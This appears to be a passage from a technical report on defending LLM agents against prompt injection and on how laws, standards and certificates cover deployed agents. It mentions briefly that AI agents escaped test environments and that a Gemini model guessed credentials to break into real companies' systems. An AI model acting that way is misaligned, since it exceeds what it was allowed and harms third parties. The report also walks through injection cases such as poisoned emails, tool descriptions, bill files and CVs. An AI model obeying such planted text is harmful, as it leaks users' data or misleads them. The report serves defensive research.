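Tool descriptions also affect which tools an agent chooses. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated all 544 scenarios on eight models, adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description. This lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. For most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a more privileged tool until the agent had tried the limited ones. The paper recommends the labels as a low-effort addition to enforced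 limits, since they don't prevent an agent from calling a powerful tool.

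## Can changing the tools protect an unchanged model, and at what cost?

If an attack needs a complete route through the agent's tools, removing one tool from that route should stop it, even if the model is as easy to persuade as before. Researchers have tested this by giving agents fewer tools, and by keeping the tools but checking each call. Both approaches can sharply reduce how often attacks succeed without changing the model. The agent can lose anywhere from none to almost all of its usefulness, depending largely on whether anyone can tell in advance which actions a task will require.

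### Choosing the tools before reading anything

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter as one of the defenses in AgentDojo in 2024. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and selects the ones the task requires. The agent can then use only those tools. For the project manager who wants a summary of her unread messages, the filter would keep the email reader and remove the file search and the mail sender. The model would still read the hidden paragraph and might try to follow it, but the agent would have no tool for sending the contract.

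With GPT-4o, the filter reduced attack success from 57.7% to 7.5% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 50.0% to 56.3%. Many AgentDojo users only want to read something, such as the number of appointments in a day, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something, so the filter can often remove the tools the attack needs. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, attacks succeeded in about 44% of them, not far below the overall rate without a defense. We would expect this if the filter limits what an attack can do but leaves the model about as likely to follow injected instructions as before.

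*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed the results for 76 AgentDojo tasks in November. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, compared with 67.1% without the filter. With a classifier that looks for injections, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks.

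These results overstate how well the filter works, because an agent can plan nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, an online shop may require the agent to log in before paying, with a login code sent by email. A filter that selects tools using only the request to buy something would likely remove the email reader, which the agent needs to get the code.

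| Test of the tool filter | Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 7.5% | 50.0% → 56.3% |
| AgentDyn, February 2026 | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 4.2% | 55.5% → 4.9% |
| AgentDyn, February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% → 0% | 57.0% → 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, February 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% → 0% | 55.4% → 0.5% |

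Even without an attack, the GPT-4o agent completed only 8.3% of AgentDyn's tasks with the filter, down from 53.3% without it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDyn on three current models in October, and the filter again cut completed tasks, from between 63% and 75% to between 8% and 9%. AgentDyn's low attack success rates are also weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the attacker's text.

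The filter also depends on each task starting with a clean context. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if a user gives the agent several tasks in one session, a planted instruction could tell the agent to wait for a task that makes the tool needed for the attack available.

### The pilot with 2.4 tools

In the November 2026 pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP*, a router cut the tools available to an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to about 2.4. The attack success rate fell from 14.8% to zero, largely because the agent could no longer call the tools the attacker needed.

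The two setups also differed in how the agent called its tools. With the router, it wrote short scripts instead of making calls one at a time. The better comparison is therefore between scripts with and without the router. Attacks succeeded in ten of 108 runs (9.3%) without it and in none with it. The runs covered only six tasks, so this is weak evidence about other deployments.

The smaller toolset did little to hinder the agent in separate tests without attacks. It completed 99.2% of 119 tasks with scripts alone and 98.3% when a router also chose the tools. Routing gets harder as the collection of tools grows. With 2,000 tools, the search that supplied the router's candidates found every tool a task needed only 44% of the time. The harness then let the agent search the whole collection, which would restore the tools the router had withheld. Nobody tested whether an attacker could trigger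 this fallback.

A poisoned description can also mislead the router, and it did so every time when the router was a prompted language model. A router trained to score each tool separately did better but still let the malicious tool through in 62% of tasks. AgentDojo's filter reads no emails or web pages, but it has a similar weakness because it relies on tool information that an attacker may have written.

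Shi and colleagues found that tool filtering only partly stopped attacks in tool descriptions. Their own defense checks each proposed call against the user's request and lists the tool separately if the call looks suspicious. They compared hiding the listed tools with isolating them. In isolation, the harness queries the model twice for its next step, once with only the listed tools visible and once with only the others, so that a poisoned description in one group can't influence a call to a tool in the other.

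| Treatment of suspect tools (GPT-4o) | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 3.1% | 62.9% | 41.2% |
| Isolated | 2.1% | 72.2% | 58.8% |

Security was about the same either way. A tool on the list may be legitimate and necessary for the task, since the attacker's description can belong to a different tool. Hiding the legitimate tool therefore often hinders the user.

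### Fixed allowlists

An allowlist is simpler than a router because the developer, rather than a model, chooses which tools the agent may call. Goel (2026) tried one in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a May study of agents with broad access to a company's systems. The agent used GPT-5.1 and had tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a software pipeline. Goel tested four scenarios, each with its own defense, in ten runs without the defense and ten with it.

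| Scenario | Defense | Unsafe runs, before and after | Successful runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell for a task that needs only file access | Tighter tool allowlist | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 |
| Repository file contains planted instructions | Content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| Agent can read secrets in its environment | Secrets removed | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Rules applied to scripts | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |

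The allowlist eliminated unsafe tool choices, but task success fell by ten percentage points, or one run. With so few runs, both changes could be due to chance. Like ToolPrivBench, the scenario tests whether an agent takes a more powerful tool than it needs. It shows that an allowlist can prevent needless use of the shell, but it has no attacker, so it doesn't measure protection against injection.

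The content filter was the only defense in the study aimed at planted instructions, and it reduced unsafe runs by just 44%. It also added almost 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed material. Goel notes that planted instructions in a relevant file are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Removing the secrets from the environment avoided the need to make that distinction. The scenarios differ too much to rank the defenses directly, but the last two suggest that a deployer can sometimes remove what an attacker wants without removing anything the agent needs.

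Li, Wang and colleagues tested an allowlist against MCPTox's poisoned tool descriptions. On Qwen-3.8-27B, the success rate of the most effective style of attack fell from 32.5% to 0.7%, while the share of requests that the model refused rose from 0.2% to 2.5%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, attack success fell from 86.9% to 16.3%, but refusals rose much more than on Qwen, from 28.0% to 55.8%.

### Permissions checked at each call

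An allowlist only controls which tools an agent can use, but the danger often depends on how the agent uses them. Progent, a system published in 2025, derives a policy from the user's request and checks each tool call against it. It can update the policy during the task, which should help when the agent discovers that the task requires a new step.

The results depend heavily on the tasks. In AgentDyn, Progent cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the task completion rate fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success fell from 20.6% to 1.6% and task completion from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to AgentDyn's larger toolsets, which average 33 tools per task. Progent makes mistakes when it assigns permissions, and over a long task these accumulate until it blocks almost every tool the agent still needs.

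*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on AgentDojo's own tasks, where Progent reduced the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. In its adaptive attacks, a language model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, and its only feedback was how many times each version had succeeded. Against GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% with Progent.

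### Tracking where the data came from

Suppose the project manager asks her assistant to email the supply contract to her colleague. The task needs the mail sender, so a filter can't remove that tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system merely permits email, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message. The system therefore has to consider where a call's contents came from, as well as which tool it uses, when deciding whether to allow it.

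CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included two of AgentDojo's developers, enforces this in software outside the model. It first turns the user's request into a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each call, it checks whether data from those sources may go into that tool. In the manager's case, the program would contain one step that sends the contract to the colleague, and text in an email could not add another.

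PACE, published in October 2026, pauses each tool call just before execution and records its arguments, rather than fixing the plan in advance. One check traces whether untrusted or secret data could flow into a harmful action. Another compares the call's effects, such as who would receive a message, with permissions that the system derived from the user's request alone. The model's output can't widen those permissions.

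Li, Wang and colleagues compared these designs on AgentDojo. Each cell shows the success rate of the most effective of three attack styles, followed by the share of user tasks completed.

| Model | No defense | Progent | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 3.0% / 57.8% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 61.5% / 64.0% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
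| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 73.8% | 69.0% / 62.9% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

PACE has the lowest attack success and nearly the highest utility with every model, but the figures call for caution. The 100% success rate against undefended GPT-5.6 Luna is hard to reconcile with Sakib and colleagues' experiment, where the older GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through AgentDojo's tool outputs. Something in the attacks or the harness may have raised the undefended rates. The PACE team also ran the competing defenses itself. In another benchmark, its five CaMeL scores for Qwen on memory attacks and utility exactly match a different defense's scores on a different test, which looks like a copying error.

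CaMeL did better on security in Ma and colleagues' tests, where it was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. In AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four models that Li, Wen and colleagues report in detail, but it also completed no tasks. CaMeL writes its program before the agent has read anything, so the program can't include a step that the agent only learns about later.

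PACE causes only a small drop in completed tasks, partly because of a compromise. Its designers prove certain guarantees for a strict version, but their experiments use a looser one that can allow a call the data-flow check has blocked if the permission check approves it. They tested the checks separately on 198 AgentDojo cases with Qwen. The data-flow check alone cut attack success from 37.4% to 0%, but completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. Once an agent has read an outsider's email, that email could have influenced almost anything it does next, so blocking every such action leaves the agent able to do very little. The permission check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. With the full system, it completed 67.2%.

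How much PACE lowers utility is also uncertain. Across the full benchmarks, it lowered utility by less than three percentage points. In the smaller comparison, it lowered utility by almost ten points on AgentDojo and reduced the share of completed AgentDyn tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Impossible, or only less likely

In the risk formula, content filters and resistance training lower the chance that the model reads or follows the attacker's text. Removing a tool or denying a call sets a later factor to zero, whatever the model does. This difference matters more when an attacker can keep trying, because repeated attempts may eventually succeed against a model that complies less often, but every attempt to steal data fails if the agent has no way to send data out.

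Attackers can keep rewording a text until a model misjudges it, but rewording can't give the agent a permission it lacks. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks illustrate this. PIGuard, a classifier that screens what the agent reads, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%.

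Many of these restrictions still depend on a model. In the tool filter, a language model decides which tools to keep, so an attack becomes impossible only if the model leaves out the tools the attack needs. The guarantee also covers only the routes the designer considered. A rule that blocks the mail sender would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent its data through an image in the chat window.

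### When the task needs the dangerous tool

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. The agent needs the file reader and the payment tool, and it must get the amount and account number from the file. If an attacker has changed the account number, the agent can pay the wrong account by doing exactly what the user asked. A rule that accepts only account numbers supplied by the user would prevent the theft, but it would also block payment of a legitimate bill.

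Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In the first type, the request specifies everything, such as a new address to put on file. In the second, as in the bill example, the user names the action but the details come from a file. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at a web address. Without a defense, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases of the third type, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. The attacker's text fits in easily in the third type because the agent is supposed to take instructions from the page.

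Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all restrict actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for all three types of task. For many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. This stops the attacker but can also stop the agent from carrying out a to-do list that includes sending a message or making a payment.

The PACE study gives a sense of how often this conflict arises. For all 629 pairings of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the permissions derived from the user's request would cover the attacker's call.

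| Environment | Pairings | Attacker's call within the user's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 144 | 84 (58%) |
| Slack | 105 | 66 (63%) |
| Travel | 140 | 47 (34%) |
| Workspace | 240 | 57 (24%) |
| All | 629 | 254 (40%) |

PACE has eight other checks that might still stop some of those 254 calls, but its toughest test didn't cover those calls. In that test, an automated attacker had up to 50 attempts per case to revise its text. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defense and in none with PACE. All 30 cases came from the group where the attacker's call was outside the user's permissions, and none came from the bank. The result supports PACE where the user's request and the attacker's goal call for different actions, but provides little evidence about the harder cases where they overlap.

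In those cases, a deployer can limit what the tool can do. A payment tool could pay only suppliers that the company has already approved, or only up to a fixed amount. With the first limit, a payment to a changed account number would fail unless the account belonged to another approved supplier. The company would have to approve each new supplier some other way. A confirmation window offers limited help if users approve dangerous requests as readily as the developers in Anthropic's test did.

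### Fewer tools do not prevent false answers

Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation. One hotel's listing contains a planted instruction that the agent should always choose it. The attack requires only the tool for reading listings, which the agent needs for the user's task, so the tool filter has nothing to remove. A permission check has nothing to block either, because the agent runs only the searches that the user requested.

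The same goes for the project manager's summary. Without the tool for sending email, the hidden paragraph can't get the contract sent out, but it could still make the assistant report a false delivery date or leave out a competitor's offer. If she then cancels an order because of the summary, she does the damage herself, using permissions that no one thought to restrict. Designs that track data, such as CaMeL, have the same limit. CaMeL can prevent an email from adding a step to the program, but the summary still has to be based on the emails' contents.

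Removing tools could make false answers harder to catch if the agent loses a second source it might have compared with the first. To defend against planted text that causes false answers, a deployer still depends on the model's own resistance, filters that recognize the text, and users who check answers before acting on them.

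## Do current laws, standards and certificates test the model or the deployed agent?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require anyone to test a company's agent for prompt injection with the tools it uses. The rules in force mostly concern the company that developed the model. Europe's security rules for complete systems start in December 2027 and cover only certain uses. The tests aimed at agents are voluntary.

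| Regime | What it assesses | Who does the assessing | Does it test for injection? | What happens when tools change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | It doesn't name injection | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The complete system | Usually the company that sells it | It requires resistance to manipulation but sets no test | A new assessment, if the change is "substantial" |
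| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer's handling of severe risks | The developer, plus outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Not specifically | Nothing specific |
| CAISI evaluations (US government) | A model with a fixed set of test tools | Government staff | Yes | The old result may no longer apply |
| OWASP guidance | Nothing; it is a list of risks | Whoever uses the list | It recommends defenses | The user should review the risks again |
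| AIUC-1 certificate | One company's agent | Outside testers and an auditor | Yes | The next periodic test may cover the change |

### The AI Act's rules for models

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems built on them. The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products, when they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025.

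The testing could include prompt injection, but the article doesn't mention it. The testing is meant to find systemic risks, which come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market and spread widely. An injection that worked on millions of assistants at once might qualify, but the theft of one supply contract would not. The same article requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but this is protection against theft and sabotage of the model and doesn't address hostile emails that target an agent's user.

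Developers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which asks them to evaluate a model with software and tools similar to those they expect it to be used with. This comes closer to testing a real agent, though no developer can reproduce the sets of tools that thousands of customers use.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows an evaluation if the Commission's AI Office lacks the information to judge whether a developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

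The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets evaluators demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as the ability to change the system's state while someone is using the model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and make the developer switch off logs that would record what they do. With this access, evaluators could attach tools to a model and attack it through them. But the regulation concerns evaluations of the model, so even a thorough one would provide little information about a particular customer's mailbox and payment system.

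The powers are also new, and the evaluation unit had only 36 people when they took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Recalling a model is a poorly targeted remedy for injection, because it would also affect agents that have no tool an attacker could misuse.

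Legal experts cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) question how far these powers reach once AI systems act outside a controlled test. In one incident, a Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. This was not prompt injection, because nobody had planted an instruction, but the damage also depended on what the model could reach.

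### High-risk systems, from December 2027

The Act's security rule for high-risk systems is closer to what a deployer needs, because it applies to the complete system. Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, a use the Act classes as high-risk. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The hidden instruction appears to fit that description well.

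The article then lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause model errors, but doesn't name prompt injection. It sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. The seller must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require a figure for resistance to attack. It leaves benchmarks to future work that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, identifies difficulties in applying both this article and the corresponding one for models.

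These obligations are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

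For most of the listed uses, the seller does the assessment itself. Some other systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The Omnibus sets out codes that describe what these bodies are competent to assess, and one of them, under emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI". The code shows that lawmakers expect agents to be assessed, but it doesn't specify how to test them. Under certain conditions, a seller can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

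The project manager's email assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not apply to it. The Commission's draft guidelines could classify more general-purpose agents as high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, explains that if a seller presents a system as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose will include high-risk uses unless the seller consistently excludes them. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

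### Does a new tool make it a new system?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples and doesn't mention tools.

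Suppose the seller assessed the recruitment agent with two tools, one that reads applications and one that saves the ranking. A customer then connects a mail sender so that the agent can invite candidates to interviews. A hidden instruction in a CV could now make the agent email other applicants' details to a stranger. If the seller did not plan for a mail sender in the original assessment, and the agent is no longer secure enough with one, the customer has substantially modified it. If the seller had already assessed the agent with the same mail sender, connecting it would not be a substantial modification.

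A seller could try to avoid reassessments by declaring that it foresaw every tool a customer might connect. The seller would then have to show that the agent is secure with all of them, which is much harder than showing that it is secure with two tools.

The definition is also circular. The rule calls for a new assessment only if a change affects compliance, but it is often unclear whether a new tool does so until someone has tested the agent with it. Recital 128 partly avoids this problem by setting a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance. Read strictly, that wording could cover almost any new tool that lets the agent read content or take actions.

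MCP makes the rule harder to apply because a server can change its list of tools while an agent is using the server. The agent's capabilities can then change even though neither the seller nor the customer has changed anything. The AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research center on regulation.

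### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so a prompt injection would have to cause harm on that scale to qualify.

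New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

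The Illinois audits will be a real improvement on developers checking themselves, but they cover only the developer. Even an audit that found no problems would not show how a customer's agent behaves with tools the developer has never seen. A company that only connects a purchased model to its own mailbox is not a frontier developer and has no duties under these laws.

### What American government testers found

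The US government's tests come much closer to testing the deployed agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's four environments. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the office workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model. On workspace tasks they had set aside for testing, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

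The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which had different tools. This is evidence that part of the weakness was in the model, and that a developer's tests can reveal something useful about deployments it hasn't seen. A developer using only the older attacks would still have reported 11%.

CAISI also had to change the agent's tools to test for some kinds of harm. It gave the agent a command line so that an attacker could try to make it download and run a malicious program, which AgentDojo had not covered. It also added attacks meant to make the agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and others meant to make it email phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three kinds of attack. The original tests did not reveal this because they gave the agent no opportunity to do these things.

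Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. The rate varied widely by goal. NIST recommends looking at the results for each goal separately, because running a malicious program is more serious than sending a harmless email.

These results come with no certificate, and CAISI doesn't approve agents for sale. In a later post, NIST calls hijacking a key area of CAISI's work and says that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also asked companies how they measure and improve their agents' security, to help it develop guidelines and evaluation methods.

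### A checklist and a private certificate

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes indirect prompt injection, and the second is the misuse of legitimate tools. Other entries cover excessive privileges, compromised tools from outside suppliers and poisoned memories. OWASP recommends giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs.

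OWASP's list treats tools and permissions as part of the security problem, which fits the evidence from filters and permission checks. But the list is guidance, and OWASP doesn't test the products of companies that say they follow it, so two such products could have very different attack success rates.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that also works on insurance for AI agents, launched a private standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. To get a certificate, a company must have outsiders test its agent against adversarial inputs, including prompt injection. A separate requirement covers unsafe tool calls. The outside testing must be repeated at least every three months, and an independent auditor reviews the company's policies and safeguards. The certificate lasts a year.

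Of these regimes, this one comes closest to testing the deployed agent, because the tested product includes the seller's own tools and safeguards. If a company buys a customer-service agent and uses it as sold, the tested agent and the deployed one may be nearly the same. But if it buys a platform and builds its own agents on it, the testers may never have seen the tools those agents use. Three months is also a long time for an agent whose tools can change during a single session.

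### What Common Criteria certifies

Security certifiers dealt with changing products long before AI agents. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which licensed laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems, and national authorities certify the results. Each certificate covers a "target of evaluation", which may be only part of a product. A document called the security target lists the version evaluated, its security functions, the threats and the assumptions about its surroundings. The accompanying guidance explains how to set up the product in the configuration the laboratory evaluated.

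The assumptions behind a security certificate can matter more than its grade. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, the fourth of seven levels of assurance. The requirements it met assumed that its users were a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and that any computers it communicated with were under the same management. The evaluation was thorough, but it did not cover systems connected to the open internet. Similarly, a test of a model with three harmless tools does not cover the same model connected to a public mailbox.

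Common Criteria also has a procedure for updates, in which the manufacturer describes what has changed and how it could affect security. If the effect is minor, the authority can extend the certificate to the new version. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. This is more practical than ignoring updates or re-evaluating the product after every one, and a similar procedure could be used when an agent's tools change.

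The scheme's evaluators also estimate how much time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product an attack would need, and the product has to withstand attackers up to a stated level. Tests of prompt injection need a similar way to describe the attacker, because their results depend heavily on the attacker's strength.

Testing an agent's resistance to prompt injection differs from testing an operating system's access controls in two ways. First, if an operating system blocks an unauthorized user from opening a file, the same version should do so again under the same conditions, but an agent that ignores a planted instruction once may follow it on the next attempt. A laboratory therefore has to estimate how often the agent resists. Second, that estimate applies only to the attacks the laboratory tried.

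An agent can also have too many possible configurations for a laboratory to test them all. If customers can switch 20 optional tools on or off, there are 2^20 possible sets of tools, or about a million, even if no one changes a tool description. A certificate could cover one set and lapse at the first change, or cover a range of sets on the assumption that the untested ones behave like the tested ones. The evidence on entry points and tool combinations gives reason to doubt that assumption.

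The comparison works best for the parts of an agent that are ordinary software. For example, a laboratory could check that a program outside the model always blocks email to unapproved addresses, and the result wouldn't depend on how persuasive the planted text was.

### Who is responsible for tools the customer adds?

Under the AI Act, datalawgy explains, a customer takes on the seller's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The company that connected a mail sender to its recruitment agent could therefore become responsible for assessing the agent.

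It would need information from the other companies involved. *Article 25* in the European Commission's edition requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any supplier of a model, tool or component in it. The agreement has to cover the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempted suppliers of free, open-source tools. Many MCP servers are open-source, so the company may have to inspect their code itself.

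Supervision is also split between the AI Office and national authorities. If one company makes both the model and the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Cowork, the AI Office generally supervises it as the agent's provider. National authorities normally supervise agents that other companies build on the same model, and they also supervise businesses that merely use Cowork. An injection that exploits both the model's weakness and a customer's badly chosen permissions could therefore concern two authorities, each overseeing part of the cause.

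The AI Act doesn't require these assessments or agreements for an agent that isn't high-risk, but other law still applies. Under Europe's data protection rules, for instance, a company that decides why and how to use personal data must secure it appropriately, whichever model it has bought. If the project manager's assistant sent customers' details to a stranger, her employer could not rely on the developer's test results alone to show that it had met this duty.

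Her employer is also the only party that can see the whole agent, including the model, the mail server and the permissions the company granted. The developer tested the model without the company's mailbox, and whoever wrote the mail server may never have tried it with that model. But the company has no access to the model's weights or training, and it probably employs no one who specializes in writing injections.

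## What would a certificate have to specify to say anything about a deployed agent?

A model's score on a prompt injection test leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know to infer whether an agent built on that model will resist attacks too. In AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on the statistics of AI testing, NIST makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the larger population of questions that the benchmark represents. A buyer needs a figure that applies beyond the test, to their own tasks, tools and attackers.

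### From "this model passed" to "my agent will resist"

The inference goes through if five conditions hold:

- The deployed agent can't take any harmful action that was unavailable to the tested agent.
- Outsiders can't plant text anywhere that the testers didn't try.
- The harness gives the model the same instructions and applies the same safeguards.
- Real attackers are no more skilled, persistent or well informed than the testers.
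- The test counted the harm that the buyer is worried about.

The deployed agent doesn't have to be identical to the tested one. If a buyer removes the mail sender, theft by email becomes impossible, so the inference from the test still holds. But adding a mail sender to an agent that was tested without one violates the first condition.

A certificate would have to specify the harness, which is easy to overlook. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful INFUSE attacks in commercial coding harnesses, the share that worked again ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. It would also have to specify the system prompt. On a set of tasks chosen because agents often failed them, explicit warnings against planted instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A company that buys the tested model but writes its own system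 prompt can't count on the lower rate.

The last condition isn't met when a test measures something narrower than what the buyer is worried about. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, gives the agent six simulated tools and counts unsafe tool calls. The paper acknowledges that an agent could pass and still give an engineer a misleading diagnosis.

### What a certificate for the model alone can offer

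A model-only certificate still helps buyers rule out weak models. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, and attacks that worked on the strongest usually worked on the others too.

The certificate should report results for each entry point separately, and the buyer should judge the model by the worse result. Otherwise the buyer could choose a model like Gemini-3-Flash, which resisted planted text in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions.

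Passing the screen shouldn't entitle the model to any particular permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on a user's accounts, argues that certification should be specific to the task, so that permission to summarize messages doesn't also authorize sending them. Without permission to send, the project manager's assistant could still be led by a hidden paragraph to distort a summary, but it couldn't send the supply contract to a stranger.

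### What a certificate for one configuration should contain

A more informative certificate would cover a deployment configuration, meaning the model version and the tools, harness, permissions, safeguards and data sources it runs with. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical certificate for a version of the manager's assistant that can't send email.

| Item | What to record | Example |
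|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, and any model that can answer in its place | One named version, reasoning on, no substitute |
| Harness | Software version and system prompt | The company's mail assistant, version 3.2 |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and argument formats, with a hash of each | Email reader, file search, calendar |
| Permissions | What each tool can read or change | Read all her mail and project files; edit her calendar |
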